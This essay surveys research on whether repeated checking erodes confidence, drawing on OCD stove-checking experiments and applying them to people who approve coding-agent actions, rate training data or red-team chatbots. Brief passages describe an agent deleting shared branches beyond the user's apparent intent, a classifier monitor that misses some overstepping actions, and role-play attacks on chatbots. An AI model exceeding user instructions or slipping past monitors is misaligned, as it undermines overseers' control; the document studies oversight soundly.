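# Does repeated verification erode the confidence and judgment of human AI overseers?

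## What human overseers of AI check, and what "repeated" and "confidence" can mean

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor an AI system and intervene when a risk appears. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The word "overseer" covers anyone who approves, reviews, rates, tests or monitors what an AI system does.

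Much of the work of overseeing AI is repetitive. In psychology experiments, people who repeatedly check a gas stove come to distrust their memory of the check, though that memory stays about as accurate as before. Whether anything similar happens to overseers depends first on what they do.

### What one check consists of

The newest of these jobs is approving an agent's actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop, in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The software can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person answers yes or no. At a checkpoint, a programmer typically sees a short command and two or three buttons.

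The person then has to work out what the command would do and whether that falls within what they asked for. The second part can be hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a codebase. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The command itself was fine, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

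A developer using Claude Code could face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% believed they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 32% checked which file the request named, and 21% approved by default. So "one check" can mean a minute's thought or a keypress, and a log of approvals records both the same way.

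Reviewing finished work is a different task, even when the same person does it an hour later. The reviewer has the whole product and usually no prompt waiting for an answer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% said they compared the code with the requirements, 56% read through the list of changed lines, and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. A radiologist does the equivalent for text when correcting an AI-written report on one patient before it goes out.

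Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, and the figures rely on developers' own accounts of their habits. Still, it would be a mistake to treat "reviews AI output" as one behaviour.

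Rating answers for training is slower and more structured. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model to score well on those predictions. For each of the more than 40,000 items in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a rater read a conversation and two candidate answers, about 6,000 characters in all on average. The rater then picked one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The rating page in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also had checkboxes for leaked private information and missing necessary information, and it showed a warning if the rater saved an item in less than 90 seconds.

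Red-teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model before a hostile user does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the tester plays a malicious user, gets the model to produce something harmful, documents the output and its potential harm, and starts again. The tester invents each test case instead of reviewing a supplied set, so a miss is often an attack nobody thought of, and there is no obvious way to count such misses.

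Finally, some overseers see only the actions that an automated monitor has blocked. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on several plans starting in August 2026, a classifier model allows or blocks the riskier actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of a small set of real actions that overstepped the user's instructions, which someone reviewing only blocked actions would never see.

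### Three things "repeated" can mean

All five jobs involve doing something many times, but the something differs.

Re-checking means that one person checks the same item, or goes through the same checking routine, repeatedly, as when someone walks back to the front door to see whether it is locked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". These results give some indication of how stable the judgments were, but they come from very few people. The study did not measure how well the raters remembered the first session or how sure they felt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect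 Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating items to test whether a rater had a real preference to report.

In serial checking, one person checks a long run of different items of the same kind, such as a teacher marking a hundred exam scripts or a developer answering permission prompts all afternoon. The length of the run is partly a design choice. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, limited each rater to a single batch of six samples, mainly to get a variety of raters.

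In redundant checking, several people, or a person and a machine, check the same item, as when two cashiers count the same till. This is nearly standard for AI training data. HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five people rate every item independently and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Developers do it less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code and 12% on another AI tool, although half required an extra human review for high-risk changes.

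These categories overlap in practice. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset used redundant checking, but each rater did serial checking, judging one pair after another. The distinction between re-checking and serial checking is even less clear. A developer who approves the same test command forty times in a day is reviewing forty separate requests, each of which could hide something new, but is also repeating one routine, which is much closer to re-checking a stove. Anyone who applies the laboratory results to approval prompts has to say which of these descriptions they are relying on.

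### Four things "confidence" can mean

Suppose a developer has just approved a request to edit a configuration file. There are at least four things they might be more or less sure of:

- that they remember the check correctly, for instance that they did open the file and look (memory confidence);
- that the verdict was right and the edit is safe (decision confidence);
- that they are good at catching bad edits in general (confidence in their own skill);
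- that the agent seldom proposes bad edits (trust in the AI).

The first concerns a past act, the second an item, the third a person and the fourth a machine, and there is no reason to expect them to move together. After two hundred harmless requests, the same developer probably trusts the agent more. Memory confidence may well have fallen, because the requests have blurred together and the developer cannot be sure of having read number 140. Decision confidence about number 140 could fall too, or it could rise if the developer has started, without noticing, to rely on the agent usually being right instead of on having looked.

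Surveys of practitioners show a split of this sort, although none of them measured all four. Of the 115 people who answered the first part of the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% believed that they fully understood how their agents behave, and 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking. Those two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of the respondents must have held both views. High confidence in one's own understanding sat alongside limited trust in the machine. (Understanding is not quite the same thing as skill at checking, but it is near enough to make the point.)

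Confidence in oneself can also fall while the work feels easier. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload. Yet developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to agree more that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (a correlation of 0.37). The survey captures only one point in time, and the doubt concerns ways of working more than skill at catching errors. Decision confidence can rise as the work gets worse. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. This pattern is close to automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

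A report that overseers "lose confidence" is therefore hard to use until somebody says which confidence, and how the researchers asked about it.

### Judgment: accuracy, calibration, sensitivity and criterion

How sure people feel is one side of the matter. How well they judge is the other, and it needs its own terms.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated reviewer feels 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety should be correct. A reviewer can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example by doubting nearly all of their verdicts when nearly all are right. Similarly, memory distrust is a fall in confidence in one's memory that is out of proportion to any fall in its accuracy.

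Accuracy is also a weak measure of oversight because it combines two things that can change separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates them. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before flagging an item. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models were the overseers, points out that a change in an overseer's accuracy may come from better detection of flaws or only from a greater readiness to flag items, and that the accuracy figure alone does not show which.

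Two proportions are enough to calculate both. Let H be the hit rate, the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. Let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a stricter criterion, in the sense that it takes more evidence to make the reviewer object. (The formulas assume that the impressions left by flawed and by sound items both follow bell curves of equal width. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual repair, which is to add half a case to the count and one to the total.)

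Suppose a reviewer checks 1,050 outputs, of which 50 are flawed and 1,000 are sound. At first the reviewer flags 40 of the flawed outputs and 100 of the sound ones. Some months later, on a batch with the same make-up, the reviewer flags 20 flawed outputs and 10 sound ones. The catch rate has halved, from 80% to 40%, and a manager who looked only at catches would conclude that the reviewer had become worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

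The last row of the table shows a second way the catch rate could have halved. The reviewer is as good as before and no stricter, but approves every other item without reading it.

| | Flawed items flagged (of 50) | Sound items flagged (of 1,000) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 100 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| Later, stricter criterion | 20 | 10 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 96.2% |
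| Later, half the items unread | 20 | 50 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 92.4% |

In the middle row, sensitivity has barely moved. With only 50 flawed items, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so a drop of 0.05 is well within sampling error. The criterion, however, has shifted by more than a full unit. The reviewer can still tell flawed work from sound work but now flags only blatant cases, so a halved catch rate need not mean the reviewer has lost ability.

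The last row has the same catch rate but a much lower d′, and the difference is visible only in the false alarms. Measured over a whole stream of items, d′ reflects attention as well as skill, so it is lower here even though the reviewer does no worse on the items they actually read.

Accuracy doesn't help here because it rises in both later rows. Flaws are so rare that a reviewer who flagged nothing would be 95.2% accurate, which is higher than the reviewer who caught 40 of the 50. Calibration can also mislead. A reviewer who felt 95% sure of every verdict throughout would be overconfident at first and almost perfectly calibrated in the middle row, despite catching half as many flaws.

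A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Between the first row and the second, the reviewer misses 20 more flaws but raises 90 fewer false alarms, which is an improvement if a missed flaw does less than four and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true of a clumsy sentence in a draft, but not of a command that deletes a production database.

By the same arithmetic, an approval rate alone can't show whether someone is checking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, and takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but the reviewer in the middle row also approves 97% of items while clearly examining them. Someone who approved 97% at random, with a d′ of zero, would have the same approval rate. To tell the two apart, an experimenter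 has to include items with known flaws, and also sound items so that false alarms can be counted.

The question is therefore which kind of repetition (re-checking, serial checking or redundant checking) changes which kind of confidence or judgment in overseers, and in which direction.

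## Memory distrust: what repeated checking does in the laboratory

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may check a stove or a lock many times and still doubt that it is off or locked. They typically say they check to feel more certain, but in the early 2000s several psychologists proposed that the checking itself increases the doubt. The claim that repeated checking lowers confidence in memory comes from experiments that tested this proposal, most of which use versions of one computer task.

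### The virtual gas stove

In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers operate a simulated six-ring gas stove on a computer. On each trial, a volunteer used the mouse to turn on three of the rings, turned them off again, and checked that they were off. After the first trial, the volunteers indicated which three rings they had just checked. They then marked on a sliding scale how confident they were in that answer, and how vivid and how detailed their memory of the check was.

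One group then repeated the routine twenty times on the stove, with varying sets of rings, while a control group spent those trials on virtual light bulbs. Everyone then took the memory test again after a stove trial. Van den Hout and Kindt call the stove practice "relevant checking" and the bulb practice "irrelevant checking". Both groups had done about the same amount of clicking by the end, so boredom or tiredness should have affected them about equally, but only the first group had been repeating the routine it now had to remember.

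In the first two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, confidence, vividness and detail all dropped substantially in the stove group and held steady in the light-bulb group. Both groups stayed good at naming the rings. However, the first memory test might have warned the light-bulb group that another was coming, so they paid unusual attention when the stove reappeared. Van den Hout and Kindt therefore ran a third experiment without the first test, with two groups of twenty, and the stove group again had vaguer memories and less confidence in them.

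Participants report which rings they checked, not whether the stove is off. A low rating means something like "I'm not sure it was those three", which is a milder doubt than a patient's "I'm not sure I turned it off".

### Real stoves and imagined ones

Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, moved the task into a kitchen. They had 50 students repeatedly turn on, turn off and check either a real stove or a real tap in a fixed ritual. After 19 trials, everyone checked the stove one last time. Memory confidence, vividness and detail fell after repeated stove checks but not after repeated tap checks. According to Jarrett (2006), in *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory*, the students who had kept checking the stove also remembered the last check less accurately than the first. This was an early sign that repeated checking might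 also make memory somewhat less accurate.

In *Don't even think about checking*, Radomsky and Alcolado had half of their 62 students check a stove by hand ten times in a row. The others sat facing away from it with their eyes closed and imagined checking it ten times. Before and after, every student did one physical and one imagined check and answered the memory questions about each.

| What the student repeated | Which check the questions concerned | Confidence (0–100), before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
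|---|---|---|---|
| Physical checks | Physical | 89.5 → 54.9 | 98.9% → 91.3% |
| Physical checks | Imagined | 79.9 → 83.8 | 92.3% → 98.9% |
| Imagined checks | Imagined | 81.5 → 41.1 | 95.6% → 82.6% |
| Imagined checks | Physical | 84.6 → 90.8 | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Confidence collapsed only for the kind of check that the student had been repeating. Accuracy fell too, but by much less. For the students who repeated physical checks, the figures work out at one wrong knob out of 93 before the repetitions and eight out of 93 afterwards. That hardly seems to justify a fall in average confidence from 90 to 55, so this is a good example of memory distrust, as opposed to a deserved loss of confidence. (The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a rating of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of being right, and the comparison is only rough.)

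Radomsky and Alcolado acknowledge that they had no group repeating an unrelated task. But if students had simply grown tired or guessed what the experimenters wanted, their confidence should have fallen for both kinds of check.

The distrust seems to wear off fairly quickly. In *Check, check, double check* (2016), Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues had 70 students do two sessions of the virtual task half an hour apart. Vividness and detail fell in the first session, recovered over the break and fell again in the second. Confidence fell in the first session and stayed low. In a second experiment, with 41 students and a real stove and sink, all three ratings recovered between the sessions, and Toffolo and colleagues consider that result more informative. If it holds, each bout of checking lowers confidence temporarily, and the losses don't accumulate. Two sessions are too few to show what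 months of checking would do.

Memory distrust may come from repetition rather than from checking itself. Medway and Jones (2013), in *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence*, had 113 people either repeatedly check a virtual object or repeatedly use it. Repeated use also caused distrust, which suggests that repeating the same actions is enough, whatever their purpose.

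The online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists one later replication of the Medway and Jones paper. In it, Burns and colleagues (2020) consistently found the usual growth of distrust in the stove task. Their title, *Not all checking decreases memory confidence*, suggests that some other checking tasks do not have this effect.

### How large the effects are

The meta-analysis *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, published online in 2017 and in print in 2019) pooled 28 studies that compared relevant with irrelevant checking and tested memory before and after the checking.

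Each effect is a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Here it measures how much further the relevant-checking group's scores fell than the irrelevant-checking group's.

| Outcome | Studies | People | g | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 28 | 1,622 | 0.887 | 0.720 to 1.054 | 0.171 to 1.603 |
| Vividness | 27 | 1,568 | 0.902 | 0.733 to 1.071 | 0.187 to 1.617 |
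| Detail | 27 | 1,568 | 0.872 | 0.709 to 1.034 | 0.205 to 1.539 |
| Accuracy | 17 | 1,112 | 0.341 | 0.212 to 0.469 | 0.202 to 0.480 |

If the changes in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.887 means that the average relevant checker lost more confidence than about 81% of the irrelevant checkers. For accuracy, a g of 0.341 means that the average relevant checker lost more than about 63% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Researchers conventionally call the first effect large and the second small.

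The confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect across studies, while the prediction interval gives a range for the true effect in a new setting similar to those studied. For memory confidence, the prediction interval runs from 0.171, an effect few people would notice, to 1.603, which would be very large. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that the stove task lowers memory confidence on average, but much less sure how much a particular variant will lower it.

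Van den Hout and colleagues found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the averages. The effect on confidence stayed between 0.836 and 0.912 no matter which single study was left out.

The meta-analysis found that repeated checking reduces memory accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, contrary to the common summary that it leaves memory itself intact. Only 3 of the 17 studies had found a significant loss of accuracy. People read the rest as showing no loss, but an effect of this size is hard to detect with twenty people in a group. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024) still repeats the old summary, citing the meta-analysis and then describing memory in the stove studies as unaffected.

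That said, the correction needs some care of its own. The accuracy effect is relative to the control group, and people in the control group often improve at the second test. Along with the meta-analysis, van den Hout and colleagues ran a new experiment on 88 students with an updated version of the task. The share who correctly recalled their three items went from 88% to 78% after relevant checking and from 85% to 94% after irrelevant checking. About half of the resulting gap came from the control group getting better. (On its own, this experiment did not show a significant effect on accuracy either.)

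The memory test is also easy. When most people score near the top, there is little room for a difference to show, so a harder test might reveal a bigger loss. Participants say they remember less detail after twenty checks, but the standard question about three rings would miss most of that loss even if it were real. Some of what researchers count as distrust could therefore be an accurate report of a less detailed memory.

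The updated software recorded which items the same 88 students checked, and at both tests fewer than half had checked exactly the items in their instructions. Most could still say what the instructions had been. The accuracy score in this task therefore largely reflects memory of the instructions rather than memory of what was checked. Van den Hout and colleagues suspect that the students were careless because mistakes had no consequences for them.

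### Why repetition might cause distrust

Van den Hout and Kindt proposed in 2003 that repeated checking makes people distrust their memory by making the stove more familiar. With a familiar object, people register what it means ("stove, off") and take in less of how it looks, such as the angle of each knob. Their later memory is therefore less vivid and detailed. Because people treat vividness as a sign that a memory is reliable, a vague memory feels untrustworthy even when its content is right.

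They also argued that familiarity makes checking automatic, just as an experienced driver changes gear correctly but can't recall doing it afterwards. A related idea is that people shift from "remembering" a check, with its sights and movements, to merely "knowing" that it took place. Van den Hout and Kindt set out to test for this shift in *Phenomenological validity of an OCD memory model*, and Radomsky and Alcolado cite two later studies that found it.

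There is good evidence that the routine becomes automatic. In the experiment with 88 students, the time per trial dropped quickly at first, then levelled off after roughly ten to fifteen trials. Both groups sped up, which fits the theory because the control group had developed a routine for one object and was then asked a memory question about another.

However, people could also get faster at checking just by getting better with the mouse. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2014), in *Automatization and familiarity in repeated checking*, used a more direct measure. While 89 people carried out checks, a computer played tones at random moments, and they responded to each one as fast as they could. If checking takes little attention, people have more left for the tones, so faster responses suggest that the checking has become automatic. After repeated checking, people responded to the tones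 faster, as the theory predicts, and became less confident in their memory.

The evidence that automatic checking causes the distrust is much weaker. If it does, the people whose checking became most automatic should lose the most confidence. Dek and colleagues tested statistically whether automatization accounted for the loss of confidence, and it did not. They also tried to keep checking from becoming automatic by changing the background behind the objects, so that the scene would stay unfamiliar. This did not make checking less automatic or reduce the loss of confidence.

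Perhaps the change was too slight. In a 2015 follow-up, also called *Automatization and familiarity in repeated checking*, Dek and colleagues changed the colours of the objects, moderately in one experiment and strongly in another. Moderate changes made the checking less automatic, but memory confidence fell as much as before. Strong changes reduced the loss of confidence and vividness without making the checking less automatic.

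That is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts, since the effect persisted when an intervention reduced its supposed cause but weakened under one that did not. In a further experiment, *Perseveration causes automatization of checking behavior in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2015) compared patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to healthy people. Changing the look of the objects again made checking less automatic without protecting confidence. Dek's doctoral dissertation, also titled *Check, check, double check*, brings these studies together. Dek calls the results on changed objects "not straightforward" and suggests that a changed appearance may act on memory directly. These results are thin support for varying a display to protect reviewers, since only the strong changes helped and nobody is sure why.

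Ordinary confusion between similar memories might explain part of the pattern. By the final test, people in the stove group have to distinguish the last set of three rings from some twenty earlier sets, so it would be reasonable for them to feel less sure than people in the light-bulb group, who have only one earlier stove trial to confuse it with. Strong colour changes would make the last trial easier to distinguish, which would help confidence whether or not the routine was automatic. Confusion would also explain why repeatedly using an object causes as much trouble as repeatedly checking it. It is a weaker explanation for a fall in confidence as large as the one Radomsky and Alcolado recorded, because their students could still distinguish the last trial from the rest nearly every time.

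Another possible explanation is a loss of meaning. Normally, seeing an object makes related ideas come to mind more easily. Giele, in a dissertation on repetition and doubt, had healthy people judge whether a picture was related to an object they had been checking. After two checks, they answered faster when the picture was related, but this advantage was gone after twenty checks. OCD patients who repeated words reported feelings of unreality and doubt, but Giele did not find the corresponding loss of meaning in them.

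Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls at all, and nobody has yet shown who is right. Radomsky and Alcolado suggest that distrust might cause errors, since a person in serious doubt may have the right knobs in mind and still name others. Van den Hout and colleagues think this unlikely, because such a large loss of confidence should then produce a larger loss of accuracy than the experiments found. They grant that errors may explain part of the fall in confidence, as people may notice that they are guessing, but only a minority of participants make errors, too few to explain a loss of confidence this large. They think it more likely that automatic behaviour first weakens conscious recollection and only later the ability to pick the right answer from a set of options.

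### How far the effect extends

Most OCD patients do fewer than twenty checks in a row. In *Exploring the boundaries of memory distrust from repeated checking*, Coles, Radomsky and Horng (2006) used a real stove to test how many checks it takes for distrust to set in. According to a later paper by van den Hout and colleagues, between two and five were enough. More repetition may still strengthen the effect. In the meta-analysis, the effect on confidence was 0.980 in studies with twenty trials and 0.625 in the others, but this comparison was exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

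The effect does not depend on danger either. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*, replaced the stove with objects that pose no threat. The 70 participants rated their confidence in their memory, attention and perception. After twenty relevant checks, confidence in memory fell, even though memory accuracy improved in both groups. Confidence in perception did not change. Confidence in attention seemed to fall slightly, but a second experiment did not confirm this.

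Staring at an object for a long time also makes people less certain of what they see. For *Perseverative and compulsive-like staring causes uncertainty about perception* (2008), van den Hout, Engelhard and colleagues asked 40 students to stare at a gas ring or a light bulb for ten minutes. Afterwards the students were less certain of what they saw, especially if they were still looking at the same object. In *Uncertainty about perception and dissociation after compulsive-like staring* (2009), van den Hout, Engelhard and colleagues tested shorter times. Groups of 16 students stared for 7.5, 15, 30 or 300 seconds, and a fifth group did not stare at all. On a scale from 0 to 500, uncertainty rose by 145 points after 300 seconds. The rise was about half as large after 15 seconds and more than four-fifths as large after 30. Staring for 7.5 seconds made no significant difference.

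These studies suggest that repetition undermines trust in the particular mental process a person repeats, not self-confidence in general. Radomsky and Alcolado's results support this, since ten imagined checks did not reduce people's confidence in a physical check.

Ben Zaken Linn and colleagues extended the finding to people checking their own bodies. They had 77 women without an eating disorder inspect six parts of their bodies, such as the arms and the waist, for nine seconds each. The women then said which part they had checked last and how certain they were. Next, one group spent seven and a half minutes examining and measuring the same body parts, 48 checks in all, while the other group did the same with parts of a toy truck. When both groups repeated the first procedure, certainty had fallen only among the women who had kept checking their bodies. About 95% of answers were correct,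 and neither group's recall changed significantly. With scores that high, the study could not have detected a small loss of accuracy like the one in the meta-analysis.

Telling people to pay more attention does not seem to restore their confidence. In *Attentional Focus During Repeated Checking Influences Memory but not Metamemory*, Ashbaugh and Radomsky (2007) asked 66 people to concentrate on their actions during repeated checks, and another 64 to attend to their surroundings as well. The researchers expected the second group to be more confident in their memories, but that group remembered more accurately without being more confident. This is further evidence that researchers have to measure accuracy and confidence separately.

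Repeated thinking also has effects, though somewhat different ones. Giele had people reason step by step from an ordinary situation to an unlikely catastrophe, as some OCD patients do. Repeating the steps made the catastrophe seem more credible, whereas repeatedly checking the stove lowered people's trust in their memory. Uncertainty rose too, but no more than in the comparison groups. In other experiments, Giele found that repeating a sentence made people less sure of its meaning, and that repeated checking made them less sure about future threats as well as about the past.

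All this work has a clinical purpose. Researchers wanted to know whether checking could produce doubt in people with no disorder, so they mostly tested healthy students. The evidence that it can looks solid. Dek found no difference between patients and healthy people in how much repetition lowered memory confidence, and the three patient studies in the meta-analysis gave an effect of 0.817, close to the 0.894 among healthy participants. Patients do differ at baseline, however. Dar, Sarna and colleagues (2022), in *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?*, pooled 19 studies and found that patients performed worse than other people and felt less confident, with the larger gap in confidence.

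The design also leaves a lot out. Participants follow a ritual someone else set, on a stove they know is harmless. They never find a ring left on, and they never have to decide whether anything is safe, which is a large part of checking AI outputs.

### When people choose to check again

In the stove task, people re-check because the experimenter tells them to, whereas OCD patients re-check because they feel an urge to. The clinical theory holds that distrust of their memory strengthens this urge, and there is some evidence that it does. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review, describes an experiment in which Cuttler and colleagues lowered people's confidence in their memory. These people then felt more doubt and stronger urges to check during a task that required them to remember to do something later.

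Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, showed 28 volunteers a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked whether it was drifting left or right. Before answering, the volunteers could check by replaying the display as often as they liked. The experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the share of dots that moved together. The task tests perceptual judgment rather than memory, so it is closer to deciding whether an item is flawed.

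The volunteers replayed the harder displays more often, as expected if people check to resolve doubt. They did this most consistently if they could reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones when rating their confidence in a separate task. Volunteers who reported a general distrust of their memory and thinking on a questionnaire matched their replays to the difficulty less closely. If that result holds up, distrust may lead people to check in the wrong places as well as too much.

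For displays of average difficulty, replaying the dots one standard deviation more often was associated with about 23% lower odds of a correct answer, and the difference was larger for easy displays than for hard ones. Baptista and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the replays may have confused people because the dots appeared in new positions each time, or that repeated checking may interfere with perceptual decisions much as it slightly reduces memory accuracy. They also call for a replication because the sample was small.

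Accuracy may have been lower on replayed trials because of which displays people chose to replay. People who saw the first display clearly had no reason to replay it, so the replayed trials probably include more of those on which somebody blinked or lost concentration. Accuracy could then be lower on those trials even if replaying helped somewhat. This would also explain why the gap was widest for easy displays, which people seldom need to see again unless something went wrong the first time. To find out whether replaying does any harm, an experimenter would have to choose at random which displays people see again.

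## Whether memory distrust reaches people who check AI outputs

Nobody oversees an AI system by clicking on stove rings. The laboratory result carries over to overseers only if their work shares whatever makes people in the stove task distrust their memory. Someone who thinks it does needs roughly four premises:

1. Overseers repeat the same routine on similar material.
2. Their confidence in a verdict rests on remembering the check behind it.
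3. Their memory of the check gets vaguer with repetition, as in the stove task, and they trust it less than it deserves.
4. People with less confidence make worse decisions, or check more than they need to.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%. Each premise also fits some overseers much better than others, so it makes more sense to ask which overseers the argument applies to than whether it holds in general.

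### Objections to the premises, and replies

The claim about routine can hold even when the items being checked differ. In van den Hout and Kindt's experiment, volunteers' memory confidence fell even though the three stove rings they checked varied from trial to trial (six rings allow twenty different sets of three). The sequence of actions stayed constant. AI outputs vary more than stove rings, which look alike: one code change renames a variable, while the next rewrites the login page. But an approval prompt also keeps the sequence of actions constant, with the same window and buttons around a new line of text.

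Enough variety might still protect confidence. Dek and colleagues reduced the loss of confidence with strong changes of colour but not with moderate ones, and a new file name in an identical window looks more like a moderate change. Repeating other routines can also have some effect on confidence. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* includes a study by Fowle and Boschen in which 60 volunteers cleaned objects instead of checking them. The volunteers became more confident in their memory of cleaning some of the objects, but not those they had cleaned repeatedly.

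Red-teaming looks like the worst fit for the premise about routine, since the tester invents each attack, but even red-teamers settle into habits. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 people try to make chatbots produce prejudiced text. Participants tended to keep a framework that had worked and swap in new characters or settings. One used role-play in five of eight attacks, casting the chatbot as a best friend, then the organiser of a student programme, then a senior manager in his fifties. So the premise seems to hold for approval prompts and is at least arguable for red-teaming, but it is probably false for someone who reviews a contract in the morning and a spreadsheet after lunch.

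The premise that confidence rests on memory is more doubtful, because overseers can usually reopen the output. The stove volunteers had to answer from memory, but a reviewer who doubts a paragraph can reread it. A reviewer who gives a verdict with the output still on the screen hardly relies on memory.

Reopening an output doesn't show whether the reviewer has already checked it. If a reviewer traced a statistic to its source yesterday, the statistic looks the same today as it would if nobody had traced it, so the reviewer has to trust their memory, find a note, or do the work again. Many of the more valuable checks leave no mark on the output, such as comparing a claim with its source or thinking through what a command would do to a half-finished backup.

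Rechecking a model's behaviour can also produce a different result. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. One of them worried about using a prompt to pick out the sexual terms from a list of 100, and how the team should reconcile the results if four runs of the same prompt gave four different ones. Repeated checks of a stove don't vary in this way. Doubt after the fourth run would be a reasonable response to an inconsistent tool rather than memory distrust.

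Logs partly make up for fading memory, because a developer who can't remember approving a request can look up the verdict. But the log doesn't show whether they examined the request before approving it, which is the doubt that matters for oversight.

A further problem with this premise is that the meta-analysis found the gap between confidence and accuracy in volunteers who answered an easy question moments after the check. An overseer may face a hard question hours later, about one item among dozens, and their memory may then be as poor as they think it is. In that case their low confidence is well calibrated, and reassuring them would do harm. The sensible remedy is to keep better notes.

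However, responsibility might make accountable reviewers doubt themselves more than volunteers in the stove task, where nothing depends on the answer. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people who check AI work are trying to regain authority over something they have partly handed to a machine, while they remain responsible for the result. Feigh traces the problem to a 1985 paper by the engineer David Woods, who called it the responsibility-authority double bind. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* lists two small relevant studies. In one, 11 patients with OCD were less confident in their memory when they had more responsibility. In the other, 28 patients were less confident than 28 healthy people under high responsibility. Because both studies focused on patients, they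 are weak evidence about AI reviewers.

The remaining question is whether low confidence leads to bad outcomes. Cuttler and colleagues found that people with less confidence in their memory felt stronger urges to check, but a busy reviewer may not have time to do so. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang (2026) draw on an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand. They report that a colleague with a chatbot can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. By their estimate, the writer of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by letting things go, which is the opposite of compulsive checking, though this evidence is anecdotal.

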